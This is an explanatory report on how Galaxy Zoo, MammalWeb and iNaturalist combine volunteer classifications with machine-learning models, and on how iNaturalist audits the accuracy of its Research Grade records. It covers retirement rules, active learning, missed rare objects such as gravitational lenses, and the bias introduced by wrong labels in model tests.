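In the same 92 days, the original project had collected 30 or more answers for only about 48,000 galaxies, so SWAP was nearly five times as fast. It used about ten answers per galaxy, but when the researchers tried stopping at exactly ten for every galaxy, the match with the original labels fell below 90%.

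SWAP did better partly because it left difficult galaxies open for longer and partly because it gave reliable people's answers more weight. In a simulation where all the volunteers were equally reliable, galaxies needed a median of 30 answers, compared with nine when the weights were based on each person's record.

Most of SWAP's disagreements with the original labels were close calls. In 69% of them, between 40% and 60% of the original volunteers had seen features, so a different set of volunteers might have produced a different label. But speed carries a risk, because two people with nearly perfect records can be enough to retire a galaxy, and even they are sometimes wrong. The researchers suggest also requiring a minimum number of answers before a galaxy is retired.

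Some images stay near 50% however many people look. In *Modeling with the Crowd*, Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues (2019) take this as a sign that the image is ambiguous. If a large share of the images stay near 50%, they advise asking professional astronomers to classify a sample. If the professionals can classify them consistently, the volunteers may not have understood the question.

Volunteers may also have known they were guessing but had no way to tell the project. Someone who could not tell whether a galaxy had two spiral arms or three had to choose. Galaxy Zoo has since tried a slider that lets people show how confident they are, as Mike Walmsley describes in *Letting Things Slide*.

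### Adding a machine

The machine in the last row of the table was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It used five measurements of each galaxy, such as how concentrated and symmetrical its light was, instead of pictures.

Each night the machine trained on the galaxies that volunteers had retired through SWAP. By day 12 it had more than 40,000 examples and its accuracy had levelled off, so the system let it classify the 230,000 galaxies still open. It retired every galaxy for which it gave one answer a probability of at least 90%, more than 70,000 in all. The others stayed open for volunteers or a later version of the machine.

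After 32 days, volunteers had retired about 112,000 galaxies and the machine about 98,000. The original project would have needed at least 35 answers per galaxy for similar consistency, so the same number of answers would have covered fewer than 27,000 galaxies. By this measure, the combined system was about eight times as productive.

The machine was less useful for galaxies with features. It retired about a third of smooth galaxies but only a fifth of featured ones. The whole system now missed six featured galaxies in every hundred instead of one. An astronomer who needs a large sample of ellipticals might accept the extra misses, but one who studies unusual discs might not.

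Some of the machine's apparent mistakes were correct. It retired 7,060 galaxies as featured, although the volunteers' votes had labelled them smooth. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues examined several hundred of these and decided that most had features, so scoring the machine against the volunteers' labels had understated its accuracy. They recommend that people review a portion of what the machine retires and that an expert check the cases with the most disagreement.

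All these gains were measured by replaying old votes on one yes-or-no question. Galaxy Zoo 2 also asked about details such as bars and spiral arms, and it may have needed 40 volunteers per galaxy mainly because only some of them reached those questions. We also can't tell from a replay how people would behave on a live site where the machine had removed the easy galaxies. They might enjoy the harder ones more, or tire of them sooner.

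### Zoobot and active learning

Galaxy Zoo's current model, Zoobot, is a neural network that predicts, directly from galaxy images, how volunteers would answer each of the site's questions and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, it might predict that between 16 and 24 of 40 volunteers would see a bar across the middle of a galaxy. Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues found its predictions about as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. They also reported about 99% accuracy, but only for galaxies on which the volunteers largely agreed.

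The uncertainty helps the project decide which galaxies to show people. If Zoobot predicts with little uncertainty that people will split evenly on whether a galaxy has a bar, the bar is probably faint, and more votes would do little to improve the model. If its prediction ranges from almost nobody seeing a bar to almost everybody seeing one, the model has not learned enough about galaxies of this kind, and people's answers would improve it.

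Choosing for human labelling the items from which the model would learn most is called active learning. One measure that Dickinson and colleagues describe for this is predictive entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to answer c, and the sum covers all possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives two answers 50% each has an entropy of 1. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.29. The project would ask people about the galaxy with the higher entropy. But entropy alone does not distinguish a galaxy that people disagree about from one that the model has not yet learned about.

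When Galaxy Zoo introduced active learning, it uploaded about 100 of the most informative galaxies each morning and asked 40 people about each. It also uploaded thousands of random galaxies and showed each to three people, to check its model, Zoobot, and look for anything unusual. Zoobot then trained on the new answers.

Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues' catalogue contains 313,789 galaxies from the Dark Energy Camera Legacy Survey (DECaLS). Volunteers gave 139,919 of them at least 30 classifications each and the other 173,870 about five each, and Zoobot made predictions for all of them. Every galaxy received about 40 classifications until June 2019, when active learning began. Most of the galaxies with at least 30 did not get them through active learning.

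### When the model is confident and wrong

Galaxy Zoo later adopted a simpler rule for pictures from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii. Volunteers had labelled up to 90% of these galaxies as smooth or as problem images, and the team thought it was showing people too many "blobs". So the site stopped showing galaxies for which Zoobot predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than two in ten volunteers would choose "featured". A galaxy could return if Zoobot's confidence fell after further training.

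*Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that began using Zoobot partway through. At least 40 volunteers classified each of the first 16,671 images without it. For the next 30,676 images, Zoobot handled the simplest objects, and fewer volunteers looked at the rest. The project discovered 51 new gravitational lenses.

The AI had probably overlooked other rare objects. In a later post on the Galaxy Zoo blog, Walmsley and two colleagues told volunteers that the AI did not understand rare objects like lenses and that many "may have been missed as a result". They asked the volunteers to look for these objects in more than 20,000 of the project's images.

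This mistake is easy to make because the nearer galaxy in a gravitational lens is often a smooth elliptical, and the light from the galaxy behind it may be only a faint arc. Zoobot could correctly predict that most volunteers would call the galaxy smooth, and the site would then hide the picture from the one person who would have noticed the arc.

If a system sends people only the cases where a model is unsure, nobody sees the model's confident mistakes, and the model gets no corrections to learn from. This also applies to systems for checking language models.

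Overall accuracy hardly reflects the loss of rare objects. Suppose a model classifies 80,000 of 100,000 galaxies with high confidence and gets 98% of them right, while people classify the other 20,000 perfectly. The combined result is 98.4% accurate. But if the sample contains 100 lenses and the model's 1,600 mistakes include 60 of them, the project has lost most of its lenses. Recovering all 60 would raise overall accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

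A random check would probably miss almost all of the rare objects. If people reviewed 1,000 of the 80,000 galaxies, they would find about 20 mistakes on average, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But on average they would find fewer than one of the 60 missing lenses, and there is almost an even chance that they would find none. To find rare objects, a project has to show every image to somebody or search for those objects separately.

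Galaxy Zoo originally took the first course. When it switched on active learning, Chris Lintott wrote in *Enhancing Galaxy Zoo* that it still needed volunteers to look at "each and every galaxy" to avoid missing anything. The later rule removed that protection for galaxies that Zoobot classified as smooth with high confidence.

### When people and the model agree

A project can instead retire an image when a person and the model give the same answer. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, tested this on 4,849 picture sequences from MammalWeb, a British wildlife project. Every sequence had classifications from registered volunteers, from visitors to a museum in Newcastle, who used touch screens and did not have to sign in, and from an AI model that had not been specially trained for these pictures.

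The researchers compared the answers with experts' labels. They used the most common answer from each group of people as its consensus, leaving out sequences with only one vote or an unbreakable tie. The consensus was right 97% of the time for registered volunteers and 71% for anonymous visitors. The AI alone was right 78% of the time. The researchers then looked only at the sequences where people and the AI agreed.

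| Who answered | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when the AI agreed | Share of all sequences with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| Consensus of registered volunteers | 97% | 97% | 68% |
| Consensus of anonymous visitors | 71% | 98% | 35% |

Agreement between people and the AI was most informative when the people were museum visitors. Neither the visitors nor the AI was very reliable alone, but they seem to have made different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6% of the sequences, and they would seldom choose the same wrong animal. An answer they shared was therefore very likely to be right. But they agreed on only about a third of the sequences, and somebody else would have to identify the animals in the rest.

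The AI did not improve on the best crowd, the registered volunteers. Their consensus was right 97% of the time without the AI, and was no more accurate on the sequences where the AI agreed. The study's figure of 96% for registered volunteers plus AI is based on the first volunteer to answer, and counts only the sequences where that volunteer and the AI agreed.

Disagreement from the AI was also a weak sign that a volunteer was wrong. By a rough calculation from these figures, the first registered volunteer was still right about nine times in ten when the AI gave a different answer. Some disagreements were inevitable because the AI had not learned to recognise several of the animals in the pictures, including brown hares, stoats and brown rats.

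The AI could save people's time. A consensus among registered volunteers needed six votes before it was more than 95% likely to be right, and one among anonymous volunteers needed 12. When one registered volunteer and the AI named the same animal, their answer was also more than 95% likely to be right. For projects in a hurry, Sharpe and colleagues suggest retiring sequences on which the two agree and sending the others to more registered volunteers. For a species that is rare or a conservation priority, they suggest choosing the method that makes the fewest mistakes on that species, even if it is slower.

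Empty pictures were harder. When people and the AI agreed that a sequence was empty, they were right less than 95% of the time under all three arrangements. Volunteers often call a picture empty when it shows a blur or only part of an animal, perhaps to avoid guessing the species. If the AI also misses the animal, the platform retires the picture, and people have little reason to look at it again.

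### What people and machines find strange

Volunteers have made some of Galaxy Zoo's best-known discoveries by noticing things that the project's questions didn't cover. Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful tested whether a machine could help them find more. Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, trained a neural network to generate realistic astronomical images and had it reproduce 1.5 million real ones. Images that it reproduced badly received high anomaly scores.

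The researchers took the 15,000 images with the highest scores and added about 185,000 chosen at random from the rest. Around 2,000 volunteers viewed the combined set in grids of 16 and clicked on any galaxies they found particularly interesting. At least ten volunteers saw each image.

The anomaly score had no appreciable correlation with the share of people who clicked, partly because many high-scoring images were faulty, with coloured streaks, patches of noise or overexposed areas. Experts sampled one group of images with high scores but few clicks and found that more than 95% of the sample had faults of this kind. The volunteers were right to ignore these images, even though the scores had correctly marked them as unusual.

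Pixel differences between the reproduced image and the original made up 80% of the score. The rest came from comparing patterns that the network had learned to detect. The images that most volunteers chose tended to score high on this second part, so Mantha and colleagues suggest giving it more weight.

The volunteers also overlooked things. They clicked most often on conspicuous objects such as rings and merging galaxies. Fewer clicked on images that someone had tagged as gravitational lenses, although these images drew longer discussions on the project's message boards. These images moved up the ranking when the researchers gave double weight to 305 people who had already classified at least 100 galaxies on the main Galaxy Zoo site. The tags came from volunteers, and the researchers left expert checks to later work.

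If only one person in ten clicks on a galaxy, that person may be the only one who knows what a gravitational lens looks like, but most aggregation rules will follow the majority. Mantha and colleagues therefore advise against discarding images that only a few people choose.

They also trained a filter to predict which images volunteers would choose, so that a future project could show people fewer pictures. With a strict cut-off, where the targets were images that at least half the volunteers would choose, the filter removed about 80% of all images but kept only about 20% of the targets. With the cut-off at one volunteer in ten, it removed half of all images and kept 58% of its targets. A filter that combined the volunteers' choices with the machine's pattern score removed about 80% of all images, as the strict one did, but kept around 40% of its targets.

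Even the most lenient of these filters would have missed about four in ten of the images it was meant to find. Such filters could also miss kinds of object that hardly anyone had picked out. One volunteer tagged six images as possible white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, and the network placed them far from the other interesting images. A filter built around the popular choices would probably have discarded them.

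### Galaxy Zoo in 2026

Galaxy Zoo now uses volunteers differently for different telescopes. For Euclid, a European space telescope, they mainly help train the model, Zoobot. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9,976 volunteers made 2.9 million annotations in a one-month campaign. Zoobot had already learned from 820,000 images and more than 100 million votes from earlier projects, according to a companion paper, *From images to multiwavelength catalogues* (2025). After training on the Euclid annotations as well, it measured about 378,000 galaxies by itself.

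The Euclid catalogue took weeks, while earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues took three and a half to five years. It covers 0.4% of the roughly 100 million galaxies that Euclid should eventually show in enough detail. That is too many for volunteers to look at each galaxy even once.

Nearly half the galaxies in the catalogue are fainter or smaller than those the volunteers labelled. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues say they cannot make any claim about how well Zoobot performs on these galaxies, because they have no human labels to compare its answers with. Experts who looked at some of them thought Zoobot did about as well as on the others. A column in the catalogue marks these galaxies so that other astronomers can exclude them.

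Galaxy Zoo has started its work on images from the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile by asking people about every image. Its first Rubin project went live in May with 10,359 images (Galaxy Zoo, *A first Galaxy Zoo:Rubin project*, 2026). They show 3,453 galaxies, each in three combinations of colour filters (Galaxy Zoo, *The Science behind the Site*). The team wants to learn which combination works best and which of the millions of galaxies in Rubin's main survey it should show to people.

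Galaxy Zoo retires each Rubin image after 40 classifications, the same fixed limit it uses for its James Webb Space Telescope images. In July, its statistics page showed an estimate of 202 more days to finish the Rubin set. Using a fixed limit is slow, but it gives the team human answers for every kind of galaxy in the set, including any that a model trained on images from other telescopes would misclassify with high confidence.

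Zooniverse has also begun to set common expectations for projects that use AI. In September, after a year of discussion with volunteers, researchers and ethics experts, it published its first AI Ethics Framework, which includes recommendations for project teams (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026, *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*).

Two other new projects show volunteers only likely candidates. Overlap Zoo asks them to check about 4,200 images, selected from earlier Galaxy Zoo projects, in which one galaxy may lie in front of another (Roberts, 2026, *Announcing the Overlap Zoo project!*). "What the Shell?" began in October with 1,000 galaxies that may have shells, structures that hold clues to a galaxy's history. Volunteers first say whether they can see shells and then draw them (Sanderson, 2026, *Show Off Your Art Skills in Galaxy Zoo*).

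Galaxy Zoo had earlier used a model to help search for ringed galaxies. Walmsley trained the model on the first half of the volunteers' answers, ran it on a million galaxies and asked volunteers to check the ones it picked out. The search found 40,000 new ringed galaxies. Volunteers could reject the model's false finds, but they could not catch the rings it missed because they checked only the galaxies it had picked.

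## How do platforms find out whether their verdicts are right?

Users can agree on a wrong name, so a platform can't tell how many of its verdicts are right just by counting how often users agree. Someone has to identify a sample of records again, more reliably than the first people did. iNaturalist has done this publicly seven times, once in 2017 and six times since January 2024. It has usually found that about 95% of its Research Grade records are correct. How reliable that figure is depends on who did the checking and what they could see.

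### Blind experts in 2017

In March 2017, members of iNaturalist's discussion group were worried about data quality. One pointed out that most records of the lesser white-fronted goose were misidentified, showed captive birds that nobody had marked as captive, or reused the same photos. Loarie (2017) responded with a plan for taxonomic experts to sign up and identify a sample of records in a "blind" version of the site's identification tool, so that iNaturalist could compare their answers with the crowd's.

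By April iNaturalist had 1,156 expert identifications. It compared each one with the name on the record just before the expert answered. In 88% of cases the expert gave the same name or a more precise one within that group. In 8% the expert put the organism on a different branch of the taxonomic tree. In the other 4% the expert presumably named only a broader group.

By May there were more than 3,000 expert identifications, and iNaturalist put the share of correct records at 92%, warning that this assumed the expert was always right. The rise from 88% is hard to put down to chance, because the identifications added after April must have matched about 94% or 95% of the time. The later experts probably worked on easier groups, or iNaturalist changed how it counted, since the crowd can't have improved that much in a few weeks.

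### The audits since 2024

In January 2024 iNaturalist started again, this time using its own users as the experts. It drew 1,000 records at random and chose 1,232 people, whom it calls validators, to review them. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 887 of the validators took part and covered 96% of the sample, with an average of four validators per record.

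A record counted as correct if the validators gave the same name or a more specific one. It counted as incorrect if they chose a different branch of the taxonomic tree, or gave a broader group and said they disagreed. It counted as uncertain if they gave a broader group without disagreeing, if they contradicted one another, or if nobody suitable replied.

Of the 534 Research Grade records in iNaturalist's sample, 95% were correct, 3% uncertain and 2% incorrect. The share correct fell to 90% when records that still needed identification were included, and to 87% for the whole sample, which also included "Casual" records.

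Only 13 Research Grade records were incorrect. Eight had a name from the wrong branch of the taxonomic tree, three had a name too precise for the evidence, and two combined photos of different organisms. iNaturalist estimated that about 350,000 of its records had this last problem, and it gave users a new way to flag them.

Whether a record counted as correct or uncertain depended partly on how cautious the validators were. In its instructions, iNaturalist suggested that they give the most specific name they were 99.99% sure of. When it published the results, it described the rule of thumb as about 99%, which allows a hundred times the risk of error. A validator who thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the organism was a lookalike would name the species under the 99% rule but stop at the genus under the 99.99% rule.

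iNaturalist raised the sample to 10,000 records in the third round, with more than 2,750 validators (iNaturalist, 2024). It announced in *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) that validators would now need experience of the species in the country where the record was made, if enough such people existed.

| Round | Records sampled | Where validators needed experience | Research Grade records correct |
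|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1, January 2024 | 1,000 | Anywhere | 95% |
| v0.2, February 2024 | 1,000 | Same continent | 97% |
| v0.3, March 2024 | 10,000 | Same continent | 95% |
| v0.4, May 2024 | 10,000 | Same country, if possible | 95% |
| v0.5, December 2025 | 10,000 | Same country | 91% |

The fall to 91% in the fifth round came from a rise in the uncertain share, from 3% to 8%, and does not mean that the records had become worse. iNaturalist found about 5,000 records correct, 76 incorrect and about 450 uncertain. Excluding the uncertain ones, 98.5% were correct, compared with 97.5% in the first round. iNaturalist had also contacted about 1,000 fewer validators than before.

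iNaturalist explained the uncertain records as ones that no qualified person had reviewed in time, and said that many were almost certainly correct. That is probably true of many, but the scoring rules also count a record as uncertain when a validator looks at it and can't confirm the species. In the first round, only three of the 14 uncertain Research Grade records lacked a reviewer. Seven had validators who could not go further than a broader group, and four had validators who disagreed. Records without a reviewer may also be harder than average, since a species that few people can identify has few people to check it.

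The sixth round, in early 2026, again sampled 10,000 records. In the forum thread *Accuracy Experiment*, a user noticed in its charts that newer records were more often incorrect or uncertain than older ones, and wondered whether the site was getting worse. Others thought the age of the records explained the difference. Experts have had years to correct a beetle record posted in 2018, while the records from 2026 were on average about three weeks old. The sample also had few records from the oldest years, with 24 from 2015 and 45 from 2016, and one commenter thought the rates were nearly flat from 2017 to 2024. To find out whether new records are getting worse, iNaturalist would have to compare records of the same age, as another user suggested, such as those that were one year old in 2020 and those that were one year old in 2025.

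### How iNaturalist chooses its validators

A user needs three "improving" identifications of a species to qualify as a validator for it. An identification is improving if the user was the first to suggest that name on a record and the community later agreed. This rule excludes people who have only pressed "Agree", which matters because many users complain about careless agreement.

Three identifications is a low threshold, though. Loarie himself pointed out that someone could label 1,000 unidentified records "honey bee" and be right about three of them by luck, or could pick names from the computer's suggestions. Identifications of one's own records count too. One validator in the third round received a beetle of the genus *Diplotaxis*, which he had only named on three records of his own. He had accepted the computer's suggestions for those and could not really verify them.

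Another participant in that round asked whether the design allowed for a deeper problem. Suppose a few overconfident people keep identifying a difficult plant as a particular species when more careful botanists would stop at the genus. The overconfident people confirm each other's names and so earn improving identifications for that species, while the careful botanists earn none because they have never used the name. When iNaturalist looks for people to check a record of that species, it will find the people who caused the mistake.

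Experience in one place can also mislead. In *Add geographical boundaries for accuracy experiments (Experiment 0.6)*, a forum thread about the sixth round, a naturalist from Tasmania said he must look like an expert on several genera, but he can identify their species only because Tasmania has so few. He said people in Victoria have more species to tell apart, so they are more hesitant but know more. Another Tasmanian had started the thread to request the boundaries after receiving plants from five other Australian states and territories and being unable to usefully identify them.

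Some people in the thread opposed tighter limits, and one pointed out that many identifiers, especially experts, name organisms from places where they don't live. Others answered that the limits could be based on where people usually identify things rather than where they live. An expert on Australian rushes who lives in the Netherlands would then still receive records from Australia. A validator who doesn't know the local species can always answer "dicot" or "plant". This doesn't make a correct record look wrong, but it wastes the validator's time and leaves the record uncertain. One botanist spent five hours on 108 plants in the fourth round, many from places where she never normally identifies anything, and asked iNaturalist to leave her out of future rounds.

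The audit can turn up things nobody was looking for. One validator in the third round identified a salamander from Mexico as *Bolitoglossa dofleini*, and apologised because this lowered the accuracy score. He searched the literature and the museum databases and found no earlier record of that species in the country.

### Should validators see the earlier answers?

The 2017 experts were supposed to work blind, but the 2024 validators used the ordinary website, where they could see the name on the record, everyone who had supported it and other validators' answers. They could also open the computer's suggestions.

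Users objected as soon as the first results came out. One thought iNaturalist should have hidden all earlier identifications, so that validators could not simply agree with them. Another wanted it to switch off the computer's suggestions as well.

Loarie replied that he had dealt with copying when he chose the validators, since only people who had been first to propose a name could qualify. He agreed that a blind test would be important for measuring the validators' skill, but said iNaturalist was only trying to measure the accuracy of the records. In the second round he stated his underlying assumption that if the validators are good enough, it doesn't matter whether they can see the earlier answers.

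That is correct, but it assumes that validators are never wrong, which is the point in dispute. A validator who is sometimes unsure can be misled by the name already on the record, which is the name they are supposed to test. iNaturalist argued that validators' mistakes could bias the estimate downwards as easily as upwards. That may be true of ordinary slips, but anchoring on the existing name always makes the record look more accurate.

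iNaturalist also relied on having about four validators per record, so that the others would catch what one missed. How well this works depends on whether they make their mistakes separately. Suppose 5% of records are wrong, and each validator overlooks a wrong name half the time. If four validators work independently, all of them overlook it in only one case out of 16, and the audit wrongly passes 0.3% of the records. If the last three follow whatever the first one did, the audit passes half the wrong names, or 2.5% of all records. It would then report that 97.5% are correct when the truth is 95%.

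Validators contradicted one another on only 1.6% of the records in the first round and 1.2% in the second. iNaturalist acknowledged that the true rate of disagreement might be higher, because validators could see each other's answers. One participant in the second round described telling another that he was using an outdated name. He thought identifications normally improve this way on the site, but noted that it made the answers less independent.

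It is hard to settle the matter from the records alone. In one case, two people identified a honey bee from Livingstone, Zambia, as a particular African subspecies. A validator knew from a doctoral thesis on the region's bees that two subspecies interbreed there and that nobody could tell them apart in a photo, so he identified only the species. The next three people all agreed with the subspecies. The validator thought they had followed the earlier names without asking whether they knew enough, and he suspected that the site's real accuracy was much lower than 95%. Loarie thought it more likely that people had different ideas about how much risk was acceptable. Either explanation fits what the three people did.

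Someone else defended open review by comparing it to work in a museum or herbarium, where taxonomists can read the labels that earlier taxonomists attached to the specimens, and nobody expects them to cover those labels. This supports showing earlier answers to someone whose job is to give each specimen the best possible name, since an earlier expert may have noticed something useful. But an auditor wants to know how often the existing labels are wrong, and reading them first makes that harder to find out.

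The validator with the honey bee proposed a test that could settle much of this. iNaturalist would choose species that are not easy to identify and give the same records to two groups. Only one group would see the earlier identifications and the computer's suggestions. He wanted to use the difference between the groups to estimate confirmation bias, though it would mostly measure anchoring.

If the second group agreed with the existing names more often, those names or the suggestions must have influenced it. That influence might be helpful, because earlier identifications can remind people of a species they had forgotten. To find out whether it helped or harmed accuracy, iNaturalist would need some records whose correct names it knew from better evidence, such as DNA or microscopic examination of a specimen. To separate the effect of the earlier names from that of the computer's suggestions,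 it would also need two more groups, one that saw only the names and one that saw only the suggestions. With thousands of volunteers in a round, it could assign them to the groups at random. In the fifth round, nearly two years after the proposal, iNaturalist was still sending validators to its ordinary identification tool.

### Why 92% and 95% don't show an improvement

It is tempting to read the two results as progress from 92% in 2017 to 95% in 2024. They measure different things.

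The 95% covers only Research Grade records, while the 2017 sample seems to have been broader. One of iNaturalist's examples of a match was a newt identified only to genus before the expert named the species, and such a record would not normally be Research Grade. It may be fairer to compare the 2017 figure with the 90% that iNaturalist found in 2024 for all verifiable records, or the 87% for the whole sample. Either comparison would suggest that accuracy fell, but that conclusion would be just as unsafe.

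The reviewers also differed. In 2017 they were experts who had signed up for the study, and in 2024 they were users whom iNaturalist had selected based on their history on the site. Only the 2017 experts were meant to work without seeing the existing names, so we would expect the 2024 reviewers to agree with those names more often even if the records were equally good. The 2017 updates counted expert identifications, while in 2024 iNaturalist counted each record once, however many people reviewed it. Nobody can say how much of the three-point difference comes from each change.

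### What the average hides

In a random sample of iNaturalist records, most are of common species, and many are easy to identify. iNaturalist said it had expected high average accuracy because species like mallards and monarch butterflies have such a large effect on the average. Only 20 of the Research Grade records in the first round came from Africa. A user who looked through them counted 12 animal species and thought nine were unmistakable. He identifies mostly insects and said he finds wrong Research Grade names nearly every day.

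The larger samples let iNaturalist estimate accuracy separately for some groups. In the third round, it estimated that 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 91%. The width of that interval suggests a sample of only about 50 records. After five rounds and more than 18,600 Research Grade records, it estimated that 76% of records of rare North American insects were correct, with an interval from 64% to 85%, based on 74 records. Both figures count uncertain records as not correct, so the other 19% of fungus records and 24% of insect records did not necessarily have wrong names.

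Photographs also limit what this kind of audit can find, no matter how many people take part. A user who knows mushrooms compared two deadly white species of *Amanita* that look nearly the same. North America had 1,748 Research Grade records of one and 59 of the other, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Among specimens with sequenced DNA, 51 were the first species and 28 the second, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. People may be more likely to sequence a mushroom that puzzles them, so the true ratio could lie in between. But if many records labeled as the first species actually show the second, validators who look at the same photos will probably miss the errors.

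iNaturalist could learn more from the same amount of work by choosing the records differently. One validator suggested making a record less likely to enter the sample if it belongs to a heavily recorded group. Each record would have a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of records in the next larger group. Mallards would still turn up more than any other species, but by his estimate there would be perhaps five of them in 10,000 records instead of 25. The places they gave up would go to species that the present samples hardly reach. To estimate the accuracy of the whole site, iNaturalist would then have to undo the weights in the calculation, which is routine in survey work. It has said itself that it will probably need a sample aimed at rare species.

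Another validator questioned what the number meant. She thought it gave the chance that experienced iNaturalist identifiers would accept a record's existing name, and she found this fairly trivial. Her description of what the audits measure is fair, but the number is less trivial than she suggests, because researchers can use it to see how many Research Grade records the site's better identifiers would reject on sight.

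### Checks from outside the site

A record can also be correct but too vague to be much use, such as an orchid labelled "plant". iNaturalist therefore reports a second figure, precision, which is 1 divided by the number of species the name could refer to. A record identified to species scores 100%, and one identified only to a genus of 20 species scores 5%. In the first round, precision averaged 99% for Research Grade records and 75% for all verifiable records.

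Precision measures how specific the names are, but not whether they could be more specific. A participant in the second round asked iNaturalist to measure whether correct records were identified as specifically as possible. Loarie agreed that this would be interesting but said it would need a different experiment.

Mesaglio and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for the plants of Western Australia, which has about 11,000 described native species and no complete guide to them. They organised a "blitz" in which experts worked through iNaturalist records from the state. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that the number of Research Grade records rose by 250%. The experts brought more than 5,000 records to Research Grade and identified to species more than 2,400 that had been placed only in a broader group. Many of the pictures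 had evidently been good enough all along, but nobody who knew the plants had identified them. The headline figure of 95% would not have reflected any of this, because it leaves out records that have not reached Research Grade.

White and colleagues (2023) compared iNaturalist records with herbarium specimens of plants from the south-eastern United States. In the discussion of the first round, Loarie cited their finding that 84% of the Research Grade records were correct, against 76% of the herbarium specimens. The 84% is well below the 95% that iNaturalist had just announced for all organisms. Different plants, a different region and different standards for a correct answer could all contribute to the gap, but it is still a reason not to apply the site-wide figure to the plants of any particular region.

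The herbarium result led users to argue about how accurate museum collections are. The user who had defended open review cited a study in which 47% of more than 1,000 ivy specimens from European herbaria had wrong names, and another in which about 20% of Texas land snails in the state's two main collections were misidentified. A curator replied that mistakes were very rare in large collections that experts look after, and that a collection with so many errors was worth a paper because it was unusual. Another user thought that expert-identified insect collections were more accurate than iNaturalist. They were probably talking about different parts of museum collections, since a big museum has some groups that a specialist has revised and others that nobody has looked at for decades.

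These figures also weaken the argument that museum practice supports open review. Taxonomists have always been able to read the earlier labels, yet a great many wrong labels have survived.

### Marking a model against the crowd

iNaturalist tests new image-recognition models by comparing their answers with the names that users have given the same records. A staff member said in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* that this was not a comparison with "any 'expert' standard". The test records are Research Grade, or would be if the organism were not captive. A score of 88% therefore means that the model gave the same name as the users for 88% of the pictures.

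The effect of wrong names in the answer key depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the crowd. The score has two parts:

score = P(label right) × P(model agrees | label right) + P(label wrong) × P(model agrees | label wrong)

Suppose that 95% of the labels are right, and that two models each agree with 90% of those, which gives each model 85.5 percentage points. On the records with wrong labels, Model A has not learned the crowd's mistakes. It names 90% of these organisms correctly but gets no credit for them, so it scores 85.5% although it is right 90% of the time. Model B has learned the mistakes and repeats the wrong label on 80% of these records. It scores 89.5%, although it can't be right more than 86.5% of the time.

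The test therefore ranks the worse model higher. A developer who relied on it would release model B, whose suggestions would lead more people to the same wrong names. This could happen with real labels, such as those for moths of the genus *Eucereon*. The 2023 model had learned one species partly from misidentified pictures, and if a test had included other pictures with the same error, the model would have scored higher for repeating it.

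There is no sign that the problem is this large across all of iNaturalist. If only 1% or 2% of Research Grade names are wrong, those errors can change the score by at most that much. But in a group where 10% are wrong, the errors could affect the score more than any difference between models does.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. iNaturalist trained an alternative version of one model to see how much the score would change, and concluded that it should expect variation of up to about 2% from sampling alone. When version 2.18 scored 88.2%, compared with 88.5% for version 2.17, iNaturalist treated them as equal (*Journal archives for January 2025*, 2025). This precaution is sensible, but it does not deal with wrong labels, because a second model trained on the same labels has the same mistakes to learn.

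A model's low score can't show whether its labels are good, because a model with perfect labels can still fail to tell two bees apart. One user doubted the 95% because he thought a model that learned from such accurate identifications should do better than its modest score. Another replied that the model mostly goes wrong for other reasons. It may learn the flower that a bee often visits instead of the bee, and it is never taught species that have too few confirmed pictures.

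Testing only on Research Grade records also leaves out many of the hardest pictures. In the second audit, 97% of the names on Research Grade records were correct, compared with only 79% on records that still needed identification. People agree faster on a clear photo of a familiar bird, and the model is probably more accurate on such a photo too. Its score on Research Grade records is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a blurry photo of a fly.

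Galaxy Zoo's figure of about 99% for its model, Zoobot, measures agreement with volunteers, and only on galaxies where the volunteers largely agreed with each other. That is the right test of how well Zoobot predicts volunteers' votes, but an astronomer who wants to know whether a galaxy has a bar also needs the volunteers to be right. Beck, Scarlata and colleagues looked at galaxies that their machine and the volunteers had classified differently, and found that the machine was often right, so matching the volunteers perfectly would have been a worse result.

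### When small errors change the conclusion

After the first audit, users tried to work out what 95% meant in practice. One multiplied the remaining 5% by 108 million Research Grade records and got 5.4 million misidentifications. Loarie answered that about two million were incorrect and three million uncertain, and that many of the uncertain ones were probably correct.

A museum curator was unimpressed by either number. He said that if he mapped where a species lives using 1,000 records and 5% were wrong, 50 of the dots might be anywhere. Another user accused him of greatly overestimating how accurate scientific data usually are. But the curator's example shows that the effect of errors depends on how the records are used. Fifty wrong records hardly change a count of sightings, but even one can extend the species' range on a map by 1,000 kilometres.

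Errors can do even more damage in camera-trap surveys, where researchers often want to know how many sites have a given animal. In an invented survey of 100 sites, a rare cat lives at ten. Each site also produces 200 pictures of a similar-looking common cat, and the classifier mistakes one in 200 of these for the rare cat, so it is 99.5% accurate on them.

At a site without the rare cat, the chance of at least one false sighting is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. About 57 of the 90 sites without the cat will therefore appear to have it, and the researchers would conclude that it lives at about 67 sites instead of ten. Collecting more pictures makes this worse, because every extra picture of the common cat is another chance for a mistake.

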